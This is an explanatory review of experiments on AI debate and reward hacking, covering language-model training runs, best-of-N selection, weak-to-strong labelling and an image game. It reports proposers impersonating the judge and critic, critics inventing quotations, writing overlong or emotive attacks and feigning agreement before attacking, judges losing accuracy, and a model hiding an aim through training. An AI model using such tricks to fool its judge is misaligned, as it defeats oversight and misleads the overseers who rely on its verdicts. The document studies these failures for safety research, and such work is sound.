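A proposer can hack the judge into accepting wrong answers, and a critic can hack it into rejecting right ones. To detect both, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the answer key. It is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and about 0 if the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones:

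MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects and FP the wrong answers it accepts. Here are three invented judges, each marking 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
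| Before training | 60 | 10 | 80% | 0.52 |
| Hacked by the proposer | 69 | 27 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Hacked by the critic | 14 | 2 | 42% | 0.17 |

The proposer's hacking lowers accuracy by only 8 points, because most of the answers are right anyway, but the MCC falls by more than half. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

### An early lead and a later decline

The single model's accuracy peaked early and then declined, while its reward kept rising and the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, accuracy peaked later, levelling off about 40 per cent of the way through training and staying there, and the judge's MCC held up for much longer.

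The single model was therefore probably ahead early on. Debate's peak was higher than anything the single model reached, so debate must have overtaken it by the time debate levelled off. That change would be in the direction debate's supporters predict, since the model had outgrown its judge by then.

But the early lead is weak evidence that direct feedback gives a better signal when the gap is small. The proposer in a debate has a quarter of the learning rate and gets half of each batch. On the crude assumption that progress is proportional to both, it would learn at an eighth of the speed, which could explain most of the early lead.

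These were the highest accuracies on the test problems:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

The answer checker scored 77.30, debate 74.74 and the single model 72.63. Debate therefore recovered 2.11 of the 4.67 points (about 45 per cent) that the developer loses by using a judge instead of an answer checker.

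That percentage is quite uncertain. The answer checker's figure comes from a single run, and the lower end of its 95 per cent interval is 75.85. At that value, debate would have recovered 66 per cent of the gap. If instead debate's peak were at the lower end of its interval, 73.69, it would have recovered 23 per cent. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87 per cent. They admit this is overconfident, because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

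Comparing peaks also makes the single model look better than it should, because a developer without an answer key can't tell where the peak is and could easily train far past it. Kenton and colleagues therefore care more that debate stays at its peak than that it gains 2 extra points, which seems right.

### What the models learned

By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the single model's solutions included commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60 per cent of the way through, almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

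In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary always types the letter on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The model reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that the secretary would type letter 9 first. It also wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", though Bob was the critic's name and this version had no critic, and called the problem an "Easy win". The judge accepted the answer.

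The mistake is ignoring that letter 9 could already be finished, or could arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, so the correct total is 704.

With a critic, the model did not develop these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one late debate, its answer depended on a value that the problem's conditions ruled out. The critic explained this in fewer than 100 words. The judge then worked through the algebra and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge recognized that it was baseless.

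Persuading the judge also seems easier to learn than mathematics. With the answer checker, the model earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, but with the judge the difference was small. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the single model hacked the judge faster. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on all kinds of questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to the question. If so, a model that learns to exploit the judge's errors on a few training problems could do the same everywhere.

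### A weaker judge

The researchers widened the gap by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its written answers to under fifty words. This judge was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They also added a version in which the proposer replied to the critic before the judge decided.

With the weakened judge, a critique and a reply worked best, a critique alone came second and direct feedback came last, on both the judge's MCC and the model's accuracy. The reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, and the model's accuracy came close to the level reached with the standard judge and a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a reply had not helped.

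This is some of the best evidence from training that a weaker judge needs more debate. The single model also hacked the weakened judge sooner, as we would expect if direct feedback gets worse when the gap between model and judge widens. Still, two judge strengths are too few to establish a trend, and a judge that isn't allowed to reason may fail differently from one that reasons freely about work beyond its ability.

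Rebuttals helped during training, but only when the judge was weak. They had made no measurable difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments with finished models.

The debates were less impressive than the results. The critic made up quotations, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and put its claims in bold and capitals. The proposer replied in much the same style. Even so, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when it saw a reply.

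### Instructions to give wrong answers

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first it obeyed, but it didn't always hide the mistake. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught it to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. With or without a critic, its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with normal instructions. Debate again held up better than direct feedback.

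The researchers also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. Peak accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary debate, but the judge's verdicts were worse, and training did not stop the critic from inventing errors.

Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. An instruction to be wrong lowers the proposer's reward from the start, so training pushes against it. A model with a hidden aim of its own might solve every training problem correctly, earn the full reward and keep the aim.

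### Critics hack the judge by default

Without a word limit, the critic began writing much longer attacks and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. According to the team's blog post, accuracy collapsed in those runs. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

Training can make a critic ignore instructions to be honest. The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it received more reward whenever the judge rejected an answer, right or wrong, so by late in training it rarely agreed that a solution was correct. A second set of instructions, which told it to make the strongest case against the proposer, led to the same behaviour.

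The word limit solved the problem, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, and a critic that can't explain it can't help the judge. The best limit probably also varies with the judge and the kind of work, and a developer without an answer key would have trouble finding it.

The critic could probably have done better, since it learned to mark solutions correctly reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for matching the answer key. When they rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only if the critic can classify answers better than the judge, but the slow improvement here suggests that even such a critic may have trouble convincing the judge.

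Part of the difficulty comes from the rules, which required the judge to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. If the critic exposes a bad step, the answer may still be correct by luck, and the judge has to work out alone whether it is. That removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which depends on the judge checking one small step.

Debate also takes more training steps than direct feedback, involves more text, and needs more complicated software. Separate weights for the proposer and critic would stop them from interfering with each other but would double the memory needed. Kenton and colleagues don't know why debate levels off below the answer checker.

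### A similar experiment with worse critics

Kenton and colleagues compare their study with a concurrent one by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained models to debate mathematics. The debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the judge was either the same model or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The direct-feedback baseline was a form of consultancy in which a proposer was trained on the judge's approval, without a critic.

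With the weak judge, the answer checker produced the most accurate proposals, followed by debate and then consultancy. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, the protocols differed little. This fits the idea that direct feedback is about as good as debate when the skill gap is small but falls behind as the gap grows. However, the stronger judge could mark these answers almost perfectly from the start, so a critic could add very little. The results also come from a single random seed, and the researchers had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy.

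The critics behaved badly with both judges. In the longer version of the debate, the critic spoke, the proposer replied and the critic spoke again. With the weak judge, verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotive language. It also learned to call a proposal correct at first and then attack it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer. The decline was slower and less severe with the stronger judge.

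### How answers can improve while verdicts get worse

Despite all this, the proposals kept getting more accurate. The training method helps explain why. The proposer wrote eight answers to each problem, and training compared each answer's reward with the average of the eight. An answer with a low reward could therefore still be reinforced if it beat that average.

Suppose four of the eight answers are right and four are wrong:

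| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Verdicts correct | Right answers' lead over the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 40% | 75% | 25 points |
| Hacked by the critic | 30% | 10% | 60% | 10 points |
| Hacked by the proposer | 98% | 96% | 51% | 1 point |

The critic's hacking makes the judge reject most right answers, but right answers still score higher than wrong ones, so training continues in the right direction with a weaker signal. A harsh attack that works equally well on every answer lowers the rewards of all eight answers, and subtracting the average reward removes most of its effect. The proposer's tricks do more damage because they raise the rewards of the answers that contain them, so training reinforces the tricks.

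If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, all eight rewards are zero and the proposer has nothing to learn from. This may have happened in Google DeepMind's runs without a word limit, which collapsed.

The two teams' conclusions about reward hacking are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem. Kenton and colleagues emphasise that debate reduced it, while Wells and colleagues emphasise that it got worse, but both saw critics exploit the judge when they had room to do so. Kenton and colleagues allowed critics at most 150 words, while Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per statement, or roughly 550 words.

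Kenton and colleagues also blame the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, which they think is why the other team restricted the model's reasoning. When most answers are right, a critic has few chances to win honestly. If 90 per cent were right, for example, a critic could win at most one debate in ten without attacking correct answers.

The direct-feedback runs also differed. The single model in Google DeepMind's study eventually lost accuracy, whereas consultancy in the other experiment was still improving when the run ended after about 100 steps. Debate's lead with the weak judge in that experiment therefore came from learning more in the same number of steps rather than from preventing a loss of accuracy.

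### Best-of-N instead of training

Training runs are expensive and hard to control, so Gould and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, used best-of-N as a stand-in for training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which came to more than 52,000 texts and cost about $500. A weaker judge then estimated how likely each solution was to be correct.

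They could use this collection to calculate what would happen if the proposer kept the best of n solutions and the critic kept the most damaging of m critiques, without generating anything new. They drew the n solutions with replacement, so the probability of picking the judge's favourite out of 50 is 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, with best-of-10 and 33 per cent with best-of-20. They could increase the selection pressure on the proposer and the critic independently, which is difficult when one model is learning both roles.

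On ten programming problems, selecting solutions to please a judge without a critic raised the judge's approval of the proposer but lowered the proposer's accuracy. With a critic, stronger selection no longer had this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. So the ranking that emerged over many training steps at Google DeepMind also appears with much milder optimisation.

Results varied by task. On visual puzzles, selection against the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, and critics and rebuttals also helped. On formal proofs, a critic reduced the hacking but a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and letting the proposer think longer worked better than debate. The main experiments covered only 28 problems, chosen because the proposer often got them wrong.

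Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to accuracy. A critic that only followed its instructions did about as well, which is some evidence against the view that debate needs two sides that train against each other. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite from preliminary training runs, in which debate with a frozen critic did no better than direct feedback.

Both results could be right. Best-of-N selects separately for each problem, so the proposer can't learn a trick that works on every problem or adapt to a frozen critic's habits. A model in training can do both, as the impersonation at Google DeepMind shows. The proposer in the best-of-N experiment may have put too little pressure on the critic for a better critic to matter, a possibility Arcadia Alignment also raises.

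Stronger selection did help on five of the ten programming problems, because the selected critics found specific inputs on which a program failed. One program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every node of a tree. A weak critic tried a tree with two nodes attached to a central node and wrongly accepted the program's answer of 6. A stronger critic gave the correct answer, 4, and the judge rejected the program.

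The right answer is 5. The first step reaches one of the outer points. Each later pair of steps returns to the centre and has an even chance of reaching the other point, so reaching it takes two more pairs on average, for a total of 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 steps. The critic was right about the program despite getting the arithmetic wrong, and it completely convinced the judge, which had to answer with a single word. An equally confident critic could presumably persuade the judge to reject a correct program.

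### Debate as help for a labeller

Debate can also help a weak model label data for training a stronger one. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) tested this with two sizes of Qwen, an open model. Two copies of the 14-billion-parameter model debated whether an answer was correct. The 7-billion-parameter model learned from correct labels, with the debates as extra input, and then labelled new examples. The larger model then trained on those labels.

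They measured how much of the difference between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels this recovered. On science questions, the small model scored 90.0 per cent and the large one 93.4 per cent with correct labels. Training on labels from the debate-assisted model gave 92.6 per cent, so it recovered 2.6/3.4, or 76 per cent, of the difference. These are the results on all four tasks:

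| Task | No debate | Assigned consultancy | One debate | Four debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 44% | 44% | 50% | 76% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 51% | 46% | 56% | 69% |
| Everyday reasoning | 30% | 35% | 39% | 57% |
| Human preferences | 35% | 25% | 35% | 70% |

In the last column, four small models each read a different debate, and the researchers averaged their labels. Much of the improvement came from this averaging. With only one debate, the final model's accuracy was 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points higher than with consultancy. Extending debates beyond three turns didn't help.

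The human-preference result would be the most relevant to RLHF, but even the large model trained on correct labels scored only 50.8 per cent on that task, where guessing gives 50. Recovering 70 per cent of a 2-point difference so close to chance means very little.

Lang and colleagues also avoided the main danger in the other experiments, because the large model learned from a fixed set of labels and could not try new answers to find out which ones fooled the labeller. The small model needed correct labels to begin with. Their results suggest that debate can improve a labeller, but they don't show how accurate the labeller would be against a model trained to exploit it.

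### From model judges to human raters

None of these four experiments used human raters. The single model's decline is the result most likely to carry over to RLHF, because RLHF also usually trains a model against a frozen scorer, the reward model. Gao and colleagues had already found the same rise and fall in that setting.

The evidence that models learn to fool human judges is weaker. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports a failed attempt to replicate the result in the one setting tested. With a more realistic set-up, the reward hacking disappeared and true accuracy rose above 70 per cent. The attempt casts doubt on part of the earlier study, but it used simulated feedback, so it doesn't show that people are hard to fool.

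So far, debate's advantage in training has been shown only with model judges. People might use critiques better than Flash Lite did, and Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people more than it helped most of their model judges. But their debaters had never trained on those people's verdicts. People might discount capital letters, but a critic could learn other ways to influence them. The word limits and how much a reply helps a weak judge also depend on particular models' weaknesses.

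Testing this directly with human judges would take a lot of their time. The runs by Wells and colleagues used 512 debates per training step, or about 51,000 over 100 steps. At five minutes per debate, judging each one once would take a person more than 4,000 hours. Repeated votes would take longer, and Google DeepMind's judge voted eight times on every answer. Kenton and colleagues expect models to do the judging, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

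Researchers could run a more practical test by collecting human verdicts on a sample of debates, training a model judge on them, and then training debaters against that judge. Arnesen and colleagues came closest when they fine-tuned their judge on human verdicts. But that judge could not read the story being debated, so the experiment tested an information gap rather than the skill gap in these mathematics studies.

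## Does debate inform the judge, or only limit how far a fixed judge is exploited?

In Google DeepMind's training runs, a single model learned to exploit the judge, while a model facing a critic mostly did not. The critic may have helped the judge assess more answers correctly by giving it information it lacked. Or it may only have reduced the reward for tricking the judge, which would keep the judge about as good as it was before training but no better. Kenton and colleagues don't have a detailed explanation of why debate kept the judge's performance stable. The difference matters for much stronger models, because if critics only prevent exploitation, the judge's own ability still limits what training can reward.

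In an image experiment from August 2026, researchers tried to separate the two explanations by varying how hard the arguing side optimised against a frozen judge, and then letting the judge learn as well.

### Four cells out of 36

The experiment builds on the pixel game that Irving and colleagues used to illustrate debate in 2018. They compared debate only with randomly chosen pixels, not with pixels chosen by a single agent, so their result doesn't show how much the opponent contributed.

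In the 2026 version, the judge is a small image classifier that sees four of an image's 36 cells. In consultancy, one agent sees the whole image, chooses an answer and reveals the four cells that make the judge most confident in it. Because the agent picks its own answer and optimizes only for the judge's approval, this setup resembles a fully trained open consultancy and is the closest the experiment comes to direct feedback. In debate, the agent chooses an answer, then takes turns with an opponent revealing cells, which neither can fake. The opponent picks cells that lower the judge's confidence in the agent's answer.

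The agents are search programs, not trained models. They try every possible sequence of choices against the frozen judge to find the best one.

The researchers used handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR10). They also made a "whitened" version of each dataset, in which every class has the same average image and no simple correlations between pixels, so the judge has to rely on more complex patterns. They measured the accuracy of both the judge and the agent's chosen answer. The accuracy of the agent's answer matters more here, as it would in training.

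### Optimising by degrees

To vary the strength of the agents, the researchers used quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015. A quantiliser ranks its options and picks at random from the top few per cent, instead of always taking the best one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

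There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells from 36. Suppose that 59 of them mislead the judge about a particular image, and that these 59 also get the judge's highest scores:

| The agent picks at random from | Chance of a misleading choice |
|---|---|
| All 58,905 choices | 0.1% |
| The top 10% | 1% |
| The top 1% | 10% |
| The top 59 or fewer | 100% |

Picking from the top 10 per cent makes any option at most ten times as likely as before. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of picking from the original options. This guarantee is useful only if the original options are mostly safe.

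The researchers applied quantilisation to the choice of cells but not to the choice of answer. Even with no optimisation of the cells, the agent still picks the answer that the judge finds most likely on average over all 58,905 choices of cells. This is a strong baseline, because averaging cancels out many of the judge's mistakes. On MNIST, the agent's answer was right 93.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.6 per cent for the judge alone with four random cells.

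### Results with a frozen judge

This table shows how often the agent's answer was right. The debate figures are for the version with four turns, and the last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that sees the whole image:

| Images | No optimisation | Consultancy, full optimisation | Debate, full optimisation | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
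| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

Consultancy fell almost steadily as optimisation increased, losing between 3.1 and 22.8 points. Debate ended between 4.0 points below its starting level and 1.8 points above it. At full optimisation, debate led consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points across the two-turn and four-turn versions.

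Debate's largest leads come from whitened images, which are rather artificial. Whitening uses each image's correct label and may have left traces of it, since the whole-image classifier did better on whitened clothing images than on the originals. On the three original datasets, debate led by about 5 to 7 points.

For the agent's answers, then, the two protocols start level and separate as optimisation increases. Judge accuracy shows an actual crossover on three datasets:

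| Images | Consultancy at its best setting | Debate at its best setting | Consultancy, full optimisation | Debate, full optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, whitened | 79.5% | 75.8% | 72.0% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 44.4% | 42.9% | 40.9% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR10, whitened | 35.9% | 33.3% | 31.5% | 33.3% |

An agent that optimises moderately helps the judge by showing it more informative cells. Beyond a certain point, the agent finds cells that mislead the judge, and debate overtakes consultancy. The ranking of debate and consultancy also changes on both clothing datasets if debate has only two turns. On the original MNIST images, consultancy is still slightly ahead at full optimisation.

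This matches the change that debate's supporters predict, with direct feedback doing better than debate under mild optimisation and worse under strong optimisation. But the agent's knowledge of the image was the same in both cases. This measure also puts debate at a disadvantage, because the opponent chooses half of the cells and tries to lower the judge's confidence.

The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly limits how far the agent exploits the judge. At its best setting, debate improved the agent's answers by only 0.4 to 2.9 points compared with no optimisation. Much larger gains were possible, because almost every image has four cells that would lead the judge to the same answer as the whole-image classifier. Debate closed about 2 per cent of the gap between no optimisation and the whole-image classifier on CIFAR10, but a third of it on MNIST, so the researchers' conclusion fits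 some of the datasets better than others.

The results also suggest that much of the improvement in the 2018 experiment might have been possible without an opponent. On MNIST, a single fully optimised agent brought the judge to 90.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.6 per cent for random cells, though this game differs in its details from the 2018 one.

### Letting the judge learn

In the second part of the experiment, the judge learned from the evidence that each protocol produced. At each step, the agents searched for their best play against the current judge, and the judge then adjusted towards the correct label. The judge could also see the agent's answer.

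The opponent played under three scoring rules, which differed in whether it had to name an answer of its own, and when. The ranges in this table cover all three rules. The figures again show how often the agent's answer was right:

| Protocol | MNIST, frozen judge | MNIST, trained judge | Whitened clothing, frozen judge | Whitened clothing, trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 90.4% | 94.4% | 50.6% | 75.5% |
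| Debate, two turns | 95.3% | 93.4–94.1% | 73.3% | 75.4–76.2% |
| Debate, four turns | 95.3% | 88.3–88.9% | 73.6% | 65.5–67.5% |

Debate's advantage disappeared. Two-turn debate did about as well as consultancy, and four-turn debate did clearly worse, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

The trained judge mostly accepted the agent's answer. This worked because the judge had also learned to penalise answers that didn't fit the cells, so an agent usually scored highest by giving the true answer. Hiding which side had revealed each cell made little difference, so the judge made almost no use of the fact that the cells came from a debate.

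When the judge couldn't see the agent's answer, its accuracy on MNIST was 95.8 per cent with consultancy and at most 92.3 per cent with debate. Knowing who had revealed each cell did help the judge in this case. Under one scoring rule, the judge's accuracy fell to about 58 per cent because the opponent often named the same answer as the agent. When that happened, their scores cancelled out regardless of which cells they revealed, so neither had a reason to pick informative ones.

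Weaker search could explain part of consultancy's recovery, but further runs suggest that it isn't the main reason. Retraining the judge made a full search too slow, so the agents tried only 1,296 plays per image. On whitened clothing, consultancy with a trained judge scored 73.6 per cent when the agent tried 324 choices of cells and 76.6 per cent when it tried 1,296. On CIFAR10, going from 144 to 1,296 choices raised the score from 44.9 to 47.0 per cent. More optimisation therefore improved the agent's answers once the judge could adapt, although it had made them worse with a frozen judge.

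### Is the opponent only a brake?

Some of the language-model evidence fits this explanation. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, a rebuttal largely compensated for the weakness, even though the weakened judge's verdicts started out worse than the standard judge's and declined at about the same rate. They suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is, as one would expect if debate mainly prevents exploitation.

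Debate has also helped judges that no model had trained against, which is hard to explain if debate only limits how far a judge is exploited. It helped in three of the five pairs of finished models that Elasky and colleagues tested, the same three in which the critic was a better grader than the judge. That makes sense if the critic is supplying information.

In the reading experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge became more accurate as training improved the debaters, which also shouldn't happen if debate only limits how far a judge is exploited. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael emphasises that debate was the only protocol in that study with a significant gain, even though the judge was much less gullible than in earlier work.

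Debate therefore seems able both to inform the judge and to limit how far a fixed judge is exploited. In the image game, the opponent could add little because the judge's average opinion over random cells was usually right. Most real questions are different. The image-game paper points out that a few random lines from a book will rarely answer a question about it, and that averaging many people's guesses from such lines could give a confidently wrong answer.

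Limiting exploitation is still useful because real judges have weaknesses. A developer could try to get the same benefit by optimising less, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that this would reduce performance too much. In the image game, debate worked fairly well even at full optimisation.

### Retraining real judges

If the result carries over, developers could improve direct feedback by updating the judge instead of adding an opponent. In RLHF, the equivalent is retraining the reward model on fresh ratings.

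Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with small language models, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. With a single round, the model's true score eventually fell below zero. After four rounds, it stayed positive even when the model had moved just as far from its starting point. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some reward hacking remained after the fourth.

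Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they kept all the old ratings and restarted the language model from its original version each round. When they instead continued from the previous round's model, it could not recover from the reward hacking it had already learned, even with a better reward model. So a developer who notices the problem late may have to discard the model as well as update the judge.

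The biggest obstacle is that the retraining in both experiments relied on labels that were correct by definition. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that training the judge and the agents together would be a particularly bad test of debate, because it assumes the truth is known. A developer can train a judge on questions with known answers, as *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes, and hope that the judge's skill carries over to harder ones. But once a model has outgrown its human raters, new ratings can repeat the raters' mistakes.

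Two recent papers discuss ways of updating a judge and their limits:

- *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) has a second language model read the answers that training is reinforcing, look for signs of reward hacking and turn them into rules. A judge then penalises later answers that break the rules. This could catch a model that impersonates the judge, but probably not a plausible wrong answer that the second model also believes.
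- *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that judges still need human preference data from outside the system. It also warns that a model and its judge can adapt to each other until they settle into a new and better hidden form of reward hacking.

It is also easy to train the judge on the wrong objective. In one version of the image experiment, the judge learned only to predict whether the agent's answer was correct. Its predictions kept improving, but the agent's answers fell to about 10 per cent correct, no better than guessing among ten classes. This is probably because a judge can predict perfectly by rejecting every answer if all of them are wrong. The researchers recommend training the judge to give a probability for each possible answer, but they don't know how to do this for open-ended questions. The judges in the mathematics studies also decided whether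 an answer was correct, so retraining them could cause the same failure.

People can learn to judge better too. Irving and colleagues suggested that instruction or practice might help, but people can't update their judgement after every training step as the image classifier did. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working better than updating the judge as models improve, because the critic improves along with the model. They didn't test this, since their judge was frozen.

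### What the image game leaves out

Exact search makes the comparison unusually clean because neither protocol can fail through poor training. But it also gives the agents perfect knowledge of the judge, which no real model has. In practice, a model might find fewer of the judge's weaknesses, and a critic might miss the best reply.

The bigger limitation is that the agents have no language, so they can't explain anything to the judge, who lacks information. The researchers point out that a judge with unlimited computing power could work out every argument from the cells alone, so arguments should matter most when the judge can't do all the reasoning itself. This game barely tests that kind of skill gap between the judge and the agents.

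They did try a simple form of communication, letting the agents attach a one-bit signal to each cell. The judge used the signals, but its accuracy changed by no more than about 1 point. The agents mostly used their signals to repeat their answers, which the judge could already see. Four bits can't explain why a proof is wrong, so this is weak evidence about debates in words.

The experiment is good evidence that debate can beat direct feedback just by limiting how far a fixed judge is exploited, but much weaker evidence that retraining the judge would remove debate's advantage for language models. Testing that would require training language models with and without a critic, against both frozen and regularly updated judges, on tasks where the judge can't reason as well as the model.
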